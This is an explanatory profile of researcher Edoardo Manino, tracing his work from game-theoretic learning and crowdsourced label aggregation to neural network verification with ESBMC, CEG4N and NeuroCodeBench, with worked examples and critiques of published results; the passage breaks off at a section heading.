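# Edoardo Manino: from crowdsourcing research to neural network verification at Manchester

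## Who Edoardo Manino is and the ideas his work rests on

Edoardo Manino is a computer scientist at the University of Manchester who studies how to prove that neural networks, and the code that runs them, behave as their designers intended. He wrote his master's thesis in Milan on learning in games and his doctoral thesis at Southampton on combining answers from many sources that are sometimes wrong. Since 2021 he has published mostly with Lucas Cordeiro, who leads the Manchester group behind ESBMC, a tool that finds bugs in software or proves that certain bugs are absent.

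Edoardo Manino is Lecturer in AI Security in the University of Manchester's Department of Computer Science, according to his staff profile. The profile is undated, so it is unclear whether he still held the post in late 2026. (A lecturer in a British university is roughly an assistant professor elsewhere.) He belongs to the Systems and Software Security group and concentrates on the automated verification of neural networks. The profile also credits him with publications on network science, game theory, software testing, the theory of machine learning, and groups of agents that learn alongside each other by trial and error. Much of his work deals with components that are usually right but sometimes wrong without warning, such as strangers paid to label photographs or neural networks that do the same job, though the game theory fits this description less well.

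### The career in dates

The earliest firm date in Manino's career is 28 April 2015, the date on his master's thesis at the Politecnico di Milano, *Sequence form based multi-agent learning algorithms for extensive form games*. He had moved to England by 2017, when *Designing Learning Algorithms over the Sequence Form of an Extensive-Form Game*, a short paper with the Milan researchers Gatti and Restelli, gave his address as the University of Southampton. His page on dblp, a large public index of computer science publications (*Edoardo Manino*), lists his doctoral thesis under 2020 and his first paper with Cordeiro in June 2021. The earliest firm evidence of his lectureship is *AI Security* (2025), a University of Manchester seminar announcement that already introduces him as a lecturer.

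| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April 2015 | Master's thesis, Politecnico di Milano | Manino |
| 2020 | PhD, University of Southampton | University of Manchester, dblp |
| June 2021 | First paper with Lucas Cordeiro | dblp |
| 12 February 2025 | Already Lecturer in AI Security at Manchester | University of Manchester |
| Undated | Same post on his staff profile | University of Manchester |
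| Not found | Start and end of each postdoctoral post | |
| Not found | Start of the lectureship | |

The record is least clear about the period between Manino's doctorate and his lectureship. According to the biography accompanying the University of Manchester seminar, he was funded for most of his research career by EPSRC (the British government's funder of engineering and physical sciences) and the Alan Turing Institute (the national institute for data science and AI). The biography doesn't give a year, post or project for either funder, so the money may have paid for part of his doctorate as well as his later work.

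The one plausible candidate for the Turing funding is *Strategic influence in dynamic opinion formation*, a pilot project listed on the University of Southampton's Alan Turing Institute pages. It studied how competing campaigns should allocate their influence when people keep changing their minds. Markus Brede led it, and one of the two co-investigators was Long Tran-Thanh, a regular co-author of Manino's. The university lists among the project's outputs a September 2020 conference abstract by Manino, Romero Moreno and colleagues, *Influencing the dynamics of correlated opinions in the voter model*, on which Manino's affiliation is still Southampton. But the project's staff list names only Brede and Sebastian Stein, and academics often write papers for projects that do not employ them.

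The same caution applies to June 2021, when Manino's first paper with Cordeiro made their collaboration public. The paper does not show when he took a job in Manchester, or what the job was.

### Statistical guarantees

Manino's research since 2021 uses a different idea of what it means to guarantee that a system works than his earlier research did. His doctoral work is in statistics, where a guarantee is a limit on how often a method errs.

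Take the simplest case. A researcher shows a photograph to n people and asks each of them whether it contains a cat. Each person answers correctly with probability p, which is greater than one half, and nobody's answer depends on anybody else's. The researcher goes with the majority. A standard result in probability theory, Hoeffding's inequality, then puts a ceiling on the chance that the majority fails to give the right answer:

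P(error) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

If each person is right 70% of the time, the ceiling is about 13.5% with 25 people and about 0.03% with 101. Over many photographs, the share of wrong labels should settle below the ceiling, but the formula doesn't guarantee that any one photograph is labelled correctly.

The upper bound can also be well above the true error rate. For 25 people the exact error rate is a little under 2%, so a researcher who relied on the formula alone would buy far more labels than necessary. Theorists therefore work on tighter bounds and on how to decide whom to ask about what. In *On the efficiency of data collection for multiple Naïve Bayes classifiers*, Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings studied a version of the second question in which several classification problems share a limited pool of predictors and someone has to decide which predictor works on which problem.

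The algebra is correct, but it applies only if people answer independently. If all 25 copy their answer from the same website, the researcher has only one opinion, and the true error rate is 30%.

### Formal verification and the need for a specification

In formal verification the aim is to prove that a system meets a stated property for every allowed input. The exact statement of the property is the specification. A program of three lines, in the style of the language C, is enough to show how the method works:

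```c
int price[4] = {10, 20, 30, 40};
unsigned int i = read_input();
if (i <= 4) print(price[i]);
```

The first line stores four prices. C numbers the entries of an array from zero, so the valid positions are 0, 1, 2 and 3. The second line takes a whole number from the user. The third is meant to reject positions that do not exist, but the programmer typed "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". If the user enters 4, the program reads whatever is in memory just past the prices.

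That sort of slip affects security as well as correctness, which helps explain why verification researchers work in a security group. Cordeiro (2022), in *Security of Software Systems with Applications on the Internet of Things*, lists confidentiality among the basic requirements of secure software, meaning that only authorised users can access the data. A read past the end of an array can expose someone's data to a stranger. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014, which exposed the memory of a large share of the world's web servers, was a read of this kind.

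A software verifier handles the three lines as follows. The specification is that whenever the program reads price[i], i is less than 4. (The variable is unsigned, so it cannot be negative.) The verifier first turns the code into a formula. The program only reaches the read if i ≤ 4, and that condition goes in. Then the verifier adds the opposite of the specification, i ≥ 4. The result is

(i ≤ 4) and (i ≥ 4), where i is a 32-bit whole number.

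Any value of i that makes this formula true is an input on which the program breaks its specification. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for such a value. It decides whether a logical formula over numbers, bits or arrays has a solution. Here the solver returns i = 4. An input that breaks the specification is called a counterexample, and the programmer can enter it to watch the program fail.

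If the programmer corrects the guard to i < 4, the formula becomes (i < 4) and (i ≥ 4), which is a contradiction, and the solver reports that no solution exists. Because the property was negated, any solution would have been a violation, so the lack of one proves that all 4,294,967,296 possible inputs are safe. The solver proves this by analyzing the formula, without testing the inputs one at a time.

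The faulty program fails on exactly one input in 4.3 billion. A statistical guarantee that it fails on fewer than one random input in a billion would be true, but it wouldn't protect against an attacker who has read the code and types 4. Any competent tester would try 4 too, but the inputs that trigger real bugs are harder to guess. However, statistical methods can handle the cat photographs, where nobody has a formula for the right answer.

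The formula also has to describe arithmetic as the machine performs it. If the programmer had written the guard as i + 1 <= 4, it would be equivalent to i ≤ 3 in ordinary arithmetic, and safe. But in 32-bit arithmetic, adding one to the largest number, 4,294,967,295, gives zero, so the test passes and the program tries to read a position four billion places beyond the array. A solver has to work with 32 bits to find this error, because one that treats i as an ideal integer will wrongly verify the program. Neural networks have a similar problem with fractions. They run on floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after almost every operation, so a theorem about the network as a mathematical function may not hold for the program that computes it.

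None of this protects against a bad specification. If the shop numbers its products from 1 to 4, the corrected program shows the price of product 2 to a customer who asked for product 1, and shows nothing to a customer who asked for product 4. The proof still holds because the specification required only that the program never read outside the array.

With neural networks the difficulty is worse, because no one knows how to write down "this image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels. Researchers usually prove something narrower, often robustness around a known example x: for every input x′ that differs from x by at most ε in each pixel, the network gives x′ the same label as x. This is precise enough for a solver, but it doesn't establish whether the label on x was right or how the network handles photographs that look unlike x. Manino told the University of Manchester seminar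 that formal methods are the key to several open problems in AI safety "as long as we can settle on an unambiguous specification".

### Bounded model checking and ESBMC

The three-line program runs from top to bottom and stops. Most software has loops, which may repeat an unknown number of times, so there is no obvious finite formula for them. Bounded model checking avoids this problem by setting a limit, k. The verifier writes out k copies of the loop's body in sequence, turns the longer program into a formula, and uses the solver to look for a violation within those k passes.

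A slightly larger program could have the same kind of mistake. Suppose it adds up an array of 1,000 sales figures, in positions 0 to 999, but its loop counts from 0 to 1,000. The first 1,000 passes are harmless, and pass 1,001 reads past the end of the array. A check with k = 10 or k = 1,000 finds nothing, while a check with k = 1,001 finds the counterexample. A bounded check that finds no bug therefore proves only that no run breaks the property within the limit, and the very next pass could still break it.

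Sometimes the verifier can turn a bounded check into a full proof by using the solver to check whether the loop could still be running after k passes. If it could not, the bounded check has covered every possible run. No value of k is large enough for a server that waits for messages indefinitely, so verifiers usually use a form of mathematical induction instead. They show that the first k passes are safe and that any k safe passes lead to another safe one. The induction step often fails for correct programs, which leaves their safety undecided. Raising k also makes the formula longer, because each extra pass adds a copy of the loop, and the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the formula's length.

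ESBMC (Efficient SMT-based Bounded Model Checker), developed by Cordeiro and his colleagues, automates this procedure for real source code, mainly C programs. Cordeiro is a Reader at Manchester, one rank below full professor. He also directs the university's centre of excellence with the chip designer Arm, according to SPLASH's 2024 conference biography, *Lucas C. Cordeiro*. By the group's own account, in the University of Manchester's *Systems and software security*, ESBMC and a sister tool for Java have won consistently over ten years in international competitions for software verification and testing. Manino and eleven others wrote the paper that accompanied ESBMC's 2024 competition entry, according to dblp.

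The limit on loops matters less for a plain neural network, because the network has a fixed number of layers and each layer has a fixed number of artificial neurons. The loops in its code therefore always stop after a known number of passes, and the verifier can choose a k that covers them all. The problem is the size of the resulting formula. A single layer that connects 100 inputs to 100 neurons takes 10,000 multiplications, and the formula has to represent each of them and the rounding that follows.

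## From games in Milan to crowdsourced labels at Southampton, 2015 to 2020

Manino's first research problem was how players learn in games that last more than one move. Most learning algorithms assume a one-shot game, in which each player picks a single action, as in rock paper scissors. A programmer can treat poker as a one-shot game by counting a complete plan as one action, where the plan fixes in advance what the player will do with every hand and after every bet. But the plans can far outnumber the moves. If a player may receive any of ten cards and must then bet or fold, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans, because each plan has to cover all ten cards, but only 20 possible moves, two for each card.

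The sequence form lists these strings of moves instead of the plans. Leduc Hold'em, a small variant of poker, has 337 such strings per player but about 10¹⁴ plans. In his master's thesis, Manino rewrote several one-shot algorithms to work on the shorter list and found that they behaved almost, but not exactly, like the originals. In the 2017 paper, Manino, Nicola Gatti and Marcello Restelli rewrote three algorithms so that each gives every outcome of the game the same probability as the original does, though for one of the three this holds only while every plan keeps some chance of being played.

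The original algorithms begin by giving every plan an equal chance. To start the same way, the new versions need the number of plans that contain each sequence, but listing the plans to count them would undo the saving. The paper instead uses a recursive count, which adds over the moves available at one decision and multiplies over the separate decisions a player may face. In the ten-card game, this gives 1 × 2⁹ = 512 plans that include betting on the first card.

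### Weighted votes

At Southampton Manino turned to crowdsourced classification, which means finding the correct label of each item from the answers of many people who sometimes err. His co-authors were Long Tran-Thanh, also at Southampton, and Nicholas Jennings of Imperial College London. Employers on sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk pay strangers a few cents per answer and put the same question to several of them, because any one may be careless. They have to decide how to combine the answers, and which question to give the next worker. The title of Manino's doctoral thesis names both problems: *On the efficiency of data collection and aggregation for the combination of multiple classifiers*. (The papers from these years acknowledge a research council project called ORCHID, whose grant number has the EPSRC's format. Some of the EPSRC funding in his biography therefore probably dates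 from the doctorate.)

The papers all use the "one-coin" Dawid-Skene model, a simplified form of a model that Alexander Dawid and Allan Skene published in 1979 for combining the judgements of several clinicians. As in the cat photograph example, the questions are yes-or-no and people err independently, but each worker j has their own probability p_j of being right, as if they tossed a biased coin for each answer. This probability is the same for every question.

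If the employer knows these probabilities, the best rule is a weighted vote in which each worker's weight is the log-odds of being right:

w = log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose yes and no are equally likely initially. One worker with p = 0.8 says yes, and two workers with p = 0.6 say no. The first vote weighs 1.386 and the other two weigh 0.405 each, so the total is 1.386 − 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.575 in favour of yes. Converting these log-odds to a probability gives yes a posterior probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.575) = 0.64, even though the majority said no. It would take four of the weaker workers to outvote the stronger one. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero, while one who is right only 30% of the time has a negative weight and is quite useful, because their no is evidence for yes.

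### Where to send the next worker

Uniform allocation, the simplest way to spend a budget, buys the same number of answers for every question. Uncertainty sampling is an adaptive rule that assigns each new worker to the question whose log-odds are currently closest to zero. Several experimenters had found that adaptive rules made fewer errors for the same money, but the best-known theorem on the subject seemed to rule out any real gain.

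Karger, Oh and Shah (2011) proved that theorem in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*. They measured the quality of a crowd by q, the average of (2p − 1)², which is zero if everybody guesses. They showed that an employer needs a number of answers per question proportional to (1/q) log(1/ε) to bring the error rate down to ε. Their uniform scheme achieves this, and they proved that for the worst crowd of a given quality no adaptive scheme can improve on it by more than a constant factor. They concluded that "asking questions adaptively does not help!" and attributed this to the workers being strangers who do one batch and leave, so that an employer cannot find the good ones and keep them.

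But two schemes that scale in the same way can still differ in cost by a constant factor. If one needs 10 answers per question and the other needs 37, the second costs nearly four times as much. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2018) set out to find these constants in *On the Efficiency of Data Collection for Crowdsourced Classification*.

They did it by treating the log-odds of each question as a random walk that starts at zero and moves up or down with each answer by the worker's weight. If the truth is yes and all workers have p = 0.8, a step is +1.386 with probability 0.8 and −1.386 with probability 0.2, so the walk rises by an average of 0.6 × 1.386 = 0.83 per answer. At height z, the chance that the favoured label is wrong is 1/(1 + e^|z|), or roughly e^−|z| when z is far from zero.

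Under uniform allocation, every walk has R steps, but the walks finish at different heights. Most end far above zero, where the label is more certain than necessary. A few end near or below zero by chance, and these produce nearly all the errors. The error probability falls roughly as (2√(p(1 − p)))^R, which for p = 0.8 is 0.8^R, or about e^(−0.22R).

Under uncertainty sampling, by contrast, the walks finish at about the same height after different numbers of steps. Workers soon agree on some questions, and the money saved on those buys more labels for the others. To bound the error, Manino and his co-authors imagined each walk stopping when it first leaves a corridor between −z and +z. By a 1944 theorem of Abraham Wald's, the average height at which such a walk stops is the average number of steps times the average rise per step. When there are many questions, the average number of steps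 is the budget per question, R. The corridor is therefore at least 0.83(R − 1) high, and the error is at most e^(−0.83(R − 1)).

So the rates are 0.83 and 0.22 per answer, and for high accuracy the adaptive employer pays a little over a quarter of what the uniform one does. In the 2019 journal article, Manino and colleagues proved that the adaptive rate is at least double the uniform rate for any mixture of accuracies. Writing E for the average over the crowd, the two rates are

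c_uniform = −log E[2√(p(1 − p))]

c_adaptive = E[(2p − 1) log(p / (1 − p))]

The difference also appears with small budgets. If everybody has p = 0.8, uncertainty sampling amounts to collecting answers to each question until one label leads by a fixed number of votes. Requiring a lead of three takes 4.8 answers on average and gives the wrong label 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.8% for taking the majority of five answers to every question. Requiring a lead of six takes ten answers on average and gives the wrong label 0.02% of the time, compared with 2% for a uniform ten answers with ties settled by a coin toss.

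The guarantee of "at least double" is weaker than the one in the 2018 paper, which proved a ratio of at least 4. In that paper's own simulations, however, the ratio was 1.9 when the accuracies were known and 1.3 when an algorithm had to infer them. The proof compared two upper bounds, and the one for uniform allocation was too pessimistic. For p = 0.8, it gives a rate of 0.18 instead of 0.22. The journal article tightened this bound and added lower bounds, so its smaller figure is more trustworthy. In the new simulations the ratio was around 3 for most crowds, and lower for crowds whose members were all only slightly more accurate than chance. These rates are for large budgets, and a small project may benefit less.

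A more elaborate adaptive rule picks the question whose next answer should yield the most information. Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings (2016), in *Efficiency of active learning for the allocation of workers on crowdsourced classification*, had already shown that this rule chooses the same question as uncertainty sampling whenever the workers' accuracies are known. An employer who knows them can therefore pick the question whose log-odds are nearest zero, without calculating the expected information.

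The journal article examined several ways in which real projects differ from the theorem's assumptions. Asking a worker the same question twice is pointless, so the most uncertain question is sometimes unavailable. With 20 answers per question, this restriction made little difference until each worker was answering a large share of the questions. Even when each worker answered 40% of them, uncertainty sampling made about a tenth as many errors as uniform allocation. The method also works on small projects, since ten questions were enough for the tenfold advantage and 50 for the full effect.

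Employers also rarely know how accurate their workers are. They can give each worker Q test questions with known answers and estimate the accuracy as (c + α)/(Q + α + β), where c is the number of correct answers and α and β describe the crowd as a whole. In the simulated crowd α was 4 and β was 3, which makes the average worker right 57% of the time. A worker who gets 7 out of 10 then has an estimated accuracy of 11/17, or 65%, because part of a good score is usually luck. With such estimates, the adaptive rate is still at least double the uniform one, provided α and β match the real crowd. In simulations with deliberately uninformative values, the ratio stayed around 3.

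### Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourcing

Test questions cost money, and many employers do without them. They infer accuracy from the answers themselves. A worker who usually agrees with good workers is probably good, and an answer that good workers give is probably right. Because these estimates depend on each other, the standard algorithms pass over the whole dataset repeatedly until they converge. Uncertainty sampling needs updated log-odds every time a worker arrives, and repeating the whole computation after each of several thousand answers is slow.

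The method that Manino, Tran-Thanh and Jennings presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2019, Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourcing (SBIC), makes one small update per answer. When a worker answers a question, the algorithm looks up the n questions this worker has already answered, adds up the current probabilities that those answers were right, and computes

p̄ = (sum of those probabilities + α) / (n + α + β)

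It then adds log(p̄/(1 − p̄)) to the question's log-odds if the answer was yes, and subtracts it if the answer was no. With α = 2 and β = 1, the values used on real data, a new worker starts with an estimated accuracy of two thirds. Suppose a worker has given two answers, which are currently estimated to be right with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6. The worker's estimated accuracy becomes (0.9 + 0.6 + 2)/(2 + 3) = 0.7, and a yes from this worker on a question with no previous answers raises the probability that the true answer is yes from 50% to 70%.

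Fast SBIC does this in the order in which the answers arrive and never revisits earlier ones. Its running time grows as T × L, where T is the total number of answers and L is the maximum number per worker. In the authors' timing tests, it was as fast as majority voting, and all the other methods were orders of magnitude slower. Its weakness is that it weighs the earliest answers with almost no information about the workers who gave them.

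Sorted SBIC fixes this by running a separate copy of the algorithm for every question. Each copy processes its own question's answers last, after learning what it can about the workers from their other answers. A project with 1,000 questions needs 1,000 copies, so the time grows as M × T × L, where M is the number of questions. If all the answers have already been collected, the copies can share most of their computation, which reduces the factor M to log M.

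The authors first tested both variants on simulated workers who followed the one-coin model, with 1,000 questions, ten answers per worker and an average accuracy of 57%. Sorted SBIC was among the most accurate methods under uniform allocation, and under uncertainty sampling it matched a computationally intensive method based on random sampling. Fast SBIC was less accurate than Sorted SBIC by a roughly constant factor. Both clearly beat majority voting, and every method did much better with uncertainty sampling.

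SBIC also has error bounds, one of which contains a misprint. Theorem 1 gives the error under uniform allocation as at most exp(−R log F), apart from a correction term. F is an average of terms of the form 2√(p̄(1 − p̄)), none of which can exceed 1, so its logarithm is negative and the printed bound grows as the employer buys more answers. The proof in the appendix of *Streaming Bayesian Inference for Crowdsourced Classification* (2019) multiplies R factors of F together, so the bound should be F^R, or exp(+R log F). For Sorted SBIC and the simulated crowd, F is about 0.953. With 40 answers per question, the correct expression gives 0.14, while the printed one gives about 7, which is impossible for a probability. The matching theorem for uncertainty sampling has the right sign. For this crowd, its formula gives a decay rate of 0.19 per answer, about four times the 0.048 for uniform allocation.

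The results on five real datasets are less favourable. The table shows the percentage of items each method labelled wrongly, and the last column gives the lowest error among the eight methods that Manino and colleagues compared.

| Dataset | Answers per item | Majority vote | Fast SBIC | Sorted SBIC | Lowest of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 39 | 24.1 | 26.0 | 29.8 | 19.4 |
| Ducks | 40 | 30.6 | 40.0 | 40.5 | 30.6 |
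| RTE | 10 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| TEMP | 10 | 5.7 | 5.9 | 6.2 | 5.7 |
| TREC | 3 | 25.7 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 21.7 |

Plain majority voting is more accurate than both variants of SBIC on three of the five datasets, by almost ten percentage points on Ducks. According to the abstract, SBIC matches the accuracy of the best existing algorithms "in all settings". This is roughly true compared with other Bayesian methods, which do about as badly on Ducks, but false if majority voting is included. The main advantage of Fast SBIC is its speed.

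### Shared mistakes and hard questions

The one-coin model leaves out pictures that fool most people in the same way, and Ducks seems to contain some. If workers made mistakes independently, their average accuracy would have to be only about 54% for the majority of 40 answers per item to be wrong on 31% of the items. That is possible, but shared mistakes seem likelier. An algorithm that takes agreement as a sign of accuracy would then give extra weight to the people who share the mistake, which would explain why the more complex methods did worse than the simple one.

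Copied answers mislead a weighted vote just as they mislead a simple majority. If the two people who said no in the earlier example were one person with two accounts, the second no would add nothing, and the probability of yes would be 73% instead of 64%. Uncertainty sampling can make the problem worse. Suppose three workers with p = 0.8 share a misconception and all give the same wrong answer. Under the model, the odds are 64 to 1 in favour of that answer, so the question goes to the back of the queue even though it needs another opinion.

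The assumption of constant accuracy is just as doubtful, since some questions are harder than others and people get tired. The employer who waits for a lead of three votes expects to be wrong 1.5% of the time. But on a hard question, where the same workers are right only 55% of the time, a lead of three is wrong 35% of the time, and the employer can't detect this from the log-odds. Varying difficulty is also a reason to use an adaptive scheme. In *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016), Khetan and Oh proved that when questions differ in difficulty, non-adaptive schemes need a larger budget, by a factor that reflects how much harder the hardest questions are than questions in general. Manino and his co-authors left varying difficulty to future work.

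They defended independence by arguing that physicians, police patrols and crowdworkers don't see each other's answers in a well-designed system. But people who can't copy each other can still be misled by the same picture. The 2019 journal article also offers its bounds for ensembles, in which several machine learning programs vote on a label, as long as the programs are independent. That condition is hard to meet, because programs trained on similar data tend to fail on similar inputs.

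Manino studied people who influence each other in a 2020 paper with Markus Brede's group, *Zealotry and Influence Maximization in the Voter Model*. In the model, everyone repeatedly copies the opinion of a random neighbour, and some people are biased against one side. Romero Moreno and colleagues found that a campaigner for that side should favour the biased people when the budget is large or the bias is mild, and the unbiased people when it is small or the bias is strong.

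## Joining Lucas Cordeiro's verification group at Manchester, from 2021

Manino's first known post at Manchester was as a research associate on EnnCore, a project led by Cordeiro on the security of neural networks. EnnCore's team page, *End-to-End Conceptual Guarding of Neural Architectures*, lists his focus as automated verification. The page is undated, but the university's entry for *Counterexample Guided Neural Network Quantization Refinement* (2023), one of the project's papers, lists EnnCore as running from 1 February 2021 to 31 December 2025. His first paper with Cordeiro appeared in June 2021, so he probably joined in the project's first few months.

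The EPSRC funded EnnCore under a call named "Security for all in an AI enabled society". This grant accounts for more of the EPSRC funding in Manino's biography. According to EnnCore's project page, the partners were the University of Liverpool, Cancer Research UK and UrbanChain, an energy-trading company.

In *EnnCore* (2022), Manino, Carvalho and colleagues set out the project's plans. They wanted to verify the program that computes a neural network, down to the individual bits, whereas most researchers in the field verified the network as a mathematical function. To get around the specification problem, they also wanted doctors and engineers to be able to state what a network must never do. They hoped that methods for explaining a network's decisions would help turn such statements into exact constraints.

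The project had two test cases. In one, a hospital predicts from biomarkers whether a patient has cancer. In the other, an energy supplier forecasts each household's electricity use for the next half hour, which requires data that can reveal a lot about the household. The project page also lists a medical chatbot, which is not in the 2022 paper. By 2022 the team had analysed the security threats in both cases but had not verified a system for either partner.

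### The people

Cordeiro's group already had ESBMC and had used it on neural networks. In 2019 Cordeiro, Luiz Sena, Iury Bessa and others published a method for checking networks that run on graphics processors. Bessa, at the Federal University of Amazonas in Manaus, had also worked with Cordeiro on the automatic design of digital controllers, the programs that keep a machine stable. He later wrote a paper with Manino and Cordeiro on replacing a network with a simpler function that bounds its output.

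Rafael Menezes, who has affiliations in Manchester and Manaus, was one of ESBMC's developers. Fedor Shmarov worked on software verification at Manchester and had moved to Newcastle University by 2024. Both wrote papers with Manino on finding flaws in concurrent programs, in which several tasks run at once and may interfere with each other. Mustafa Mustafa, a specialist in the security and privacy of smart energy grids, co-wrote one of these papers and later worked with Manino on running neural networks on encrypted data.

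André Freitas, who leads a Manchester laboratory on language and explainable reasoning, supplied the linguistics for Manino's tests of language models, together with Danilo Carvalho and Julia Rozanova. The other senior members were Gavin Brown (machine learning), Mikel Luján (processors) and Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, who had helped start research on verifying and testing neural networks.

### Compressing a network with CEG4N

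Manino's first two papers with the group, both from 2021, were about quantised networks, which store their numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Sena was the first author of one, and Xidan Song was the first author of the other, which introduced a tool called QNNVerifier, according to dblp.

The method uses ESBMC to check the network's code. To make the formula smaller, the verifier first computes the range of each variable, removes code that doesn't affect the property, and uses a finite set of values to approximate curved activation functions, which turn a neuron's weighted sum into its output. Manino and colleagues tested the method on 52 cases and reported that most runs on small and medium networks finished in minutes. Verification time was related to the number of bits only up to 14 bits.

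Quantisation can change a network's answers. Suppose the weights in one layer, the numbers it multiplies its inputs by, lie between −0.7 and 0.7. With three bits, the spacing between the available values is 1.4/(2³ − 1) = 0.2, so a weight of 0.33 becomes 0.4. With eight bits, the spacing is 1.4/255 and the weight becomes 0.329. Engineers usually check a compressed network by measuring its accuracy on test examples, which may miss the inputs it gets wrong.

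Matos, Bessa and colleagues (2022), in *CEG4N*, wanted a proof that the compressed network picks the same label as the original. Manino was one of the five authors. Their method works as follows:

1. CEG4N starts with a few example inputs from the dataset.
2. A genetic algorithm, which improves a pool of candidate solutions by mixing and mutating them, looks for the smallest number of bits per layer that leaves the label of every input in the set unchanged. Each layer can have between 2 and 52 bits, so a network with seven layers has about a trillion combinations.
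3. CEG4N writes out the original and the compressed network as C code. ESBMC then searches a region around one example of each class for an input that the two networks label differently.
4. If ESBMC finds such an input, CEG4N adds this counterexample to the set and returns to step 2. If ESBMC proves that there is none, CEG4N stops and outputs the compressed network. If even 52 bits in every layer are not enough, it reports failure.

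The authors tested this on small classifiers for iris flowers, wheat seeds and handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), and on five networks of 300 neurons each for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Twelve of the 14 runs they reported finished. The small classifiers needed 2 to 4 bits per layer, and the ACAS Xu networks needed 5 to 14. For the digits, the runs finished only when ESBMC could vary at most ten of an image's 784 pixels, and both runs with all 784 timed out.

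Every run that finished took only one iteration. ESBMC never found a counterexample in these runs, so the feedback loop that gives the method its name contributed nothing to the results.

The authors compared accuracy with that of GPFQ, an existing method that quantises one neuron at a time and is designed to keep its output close to the original. The table gives the percentage of test examples each network labelled correctly.

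| Network | Original | CEG4N | GPFQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 93.3 | 83.3 | 23.3 |
| Seeds, 2 neurons | 88.1 | 85.7 | 64.3 |
| Seeds, 15 neurons | 90.0 | 85.7 | 40.5 |
| MNIST, smaller | 92.0 | 86.7 | 91.3 |
| MNIST, larger | 93.7 | 92.6 | 92.6 |

CEG4N's proof covers only a region around one example of each class, so labels can change elsewhere. Some must have changed in the Iris network, which lost ten percentage points of accuracy, although according to the abstract CEG4N guarantees that "the network's output does not change after quantization". The abstract's claim of "up to 72% better accuracy" than existing techniques is also hard to match with the table, where the largest gap is 60 percentage points.

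The journal version raised the figure to 163%. This probably comes from an Iris network in the first author's doctoral thesis. The network scored 96.7% with CEG4N and 36.7% with GPFQ, a relative improvement of 163%. The percentages suggest a test set of 30 flowers, with 29 classified correctly using CEG4N and 11 using GPFQ.

The thesis *An automated method for neural network quantization refinement* (Matos Júnior, 2025) is a much harder test of the idea. It reports 81 runs, with a 20-minute limit for each check. Only 17 succeeded with ESBMC, all on Iris or Seeds, while 33 succeeded with NNEquiv, a verifier built to compare neural networks. ESBMC completed none of the ACAS Xu runs, although all five had succeeded in 2022. The thesis used a different property for those networks, which required their numerical outputs to stay within 0.05 of the originals.

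The loop did affect the result for one small Iris network. The network needed 3 bits in each layer when the regions around the examples were narrow. When the regions were five times as wide, ESBMC found ten counterexamples, and CEG4N ended with 12, 10 and 10 bits in the layers.

The verifiers also disagree. For another Iris network and the widest regions, CEG4N stopped without a solution after ESBMC had found seven counterexamples, while NNEquiv accepted a version with 2, 2 and 3 bits at the first attempt. If they checked the same regions, it is hard to see how both can be right. Matos Júnior acknowledges that ESBMC finds counterexamples that NNEquiv misses, and that NNEquiv reports many false ones.

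The best argument for the approach comes from a test of its rival, GPFQ. Matos Júnior used NNEquiv to check 31 networks that GPFQ had compressed and found only 8 equivalent to the originals. One of the other 23 was more accurate than its original, at 93.3% instead of 90%, so an accuracy test alone would have passed it. Some of the 23 failures may be false alarms, given NNEquiv's record of producing them.

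### Can software verifiers handle neural network code?

CEG4N depends on how well its verifier analyses C code. In 2023 Manino, Menezes, Shmarov and Cordeiro tested verifiers on neural networks written in C and found that ESBMC and its competitors performed poorly.

Dedicated neural network verifiers usually don't model rounding or memory, so they can't detect when a program reads past the end of the weight array or produces a number too large for its format. Manino, Menezes and colleagues point out in *NeuroCodeBench* (2023) that such faults can give wrong results, expose sensitive data or corrupt the system the network runs on.

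General software verifiers can look for these faults, but nobody had systematically measured how well they handle neural networks. The standard competition for such tools had over 15,000 C programs but no category for neural networks or the mathematical functions they use. NeuroCodeBench supplied 32 networks and 607 properties. Its authors used tools that convert networks into plain C for microcontrollers, because the mainstream libraries, PyTorch and TensorFlow, mix several languages in a way that software verifiers can't analyze.

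| Category | Properties that hold | Properties that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Maths library | 33 | 11 |
| Activation functions | 40 | 16 |
| Error-correcting networks | 47 | 33 |
| Transfer function approximation | 48 | 48 |
| Probability density estimation | 22 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning | 103 | 193 |

A benchmark needs right answers that don't depend on the tools it tests. For the first three categories these follow from the mathematics, and for the last two they come from an independent competition for neural network verifiers. For the transfer functions, which describe how an electrical component responds to a signal, the authors used brute force. They trained 16 networks to imitate the polynomial

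f(x) = 0.125x⁴ − 0.25x³ − 0.75x² + x + 0.5

for x between −2 and 3, and then ran each network on every 32-bit floating-point number in that range, which is about 2.15 billion inputs. This told them exactly where each network was least accurate and by how much. They could then write six properties per network of the form "the error in this interval stays below ε", with three values of ε that hold and three that fail. (Brute force works here because the network has only one input. With two there would be more than four quintillion cases.)

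Manino and his co-authors ran six leading verifiers from the 2023 competition, including ESBMC, CBMC, CPAchecker and Ultimate Automizer, with 900 seconds of processor time per property. All six gave many wrong verdicts relative to right ones and failed to give correct verdicts on most of the properties. Wrong verdicts are worse than timeouts, which only waste the user's time, because a wrong verdict may certify a faulty program.

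One likely cause is the standard C math library. A common activation function is 1/(1 + e^−x), which always lies between 0 and 1. The program calls a library function to compute the exponential, and a verifier that has no model of this function may have to assume it can return any value. If the verifier assumes it returns −3, the result is 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, and the verifier reports a counterexample that no real run could produce. The other problem was network size, as about half of the undecided cases were timeouts on the larger networks, which were still tiny, with at most 1,024 neurons.

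The authors planned to write the missing models of the library functions and submit the benchmark to the competition. A larger second version followed.

### Work on ESBMC

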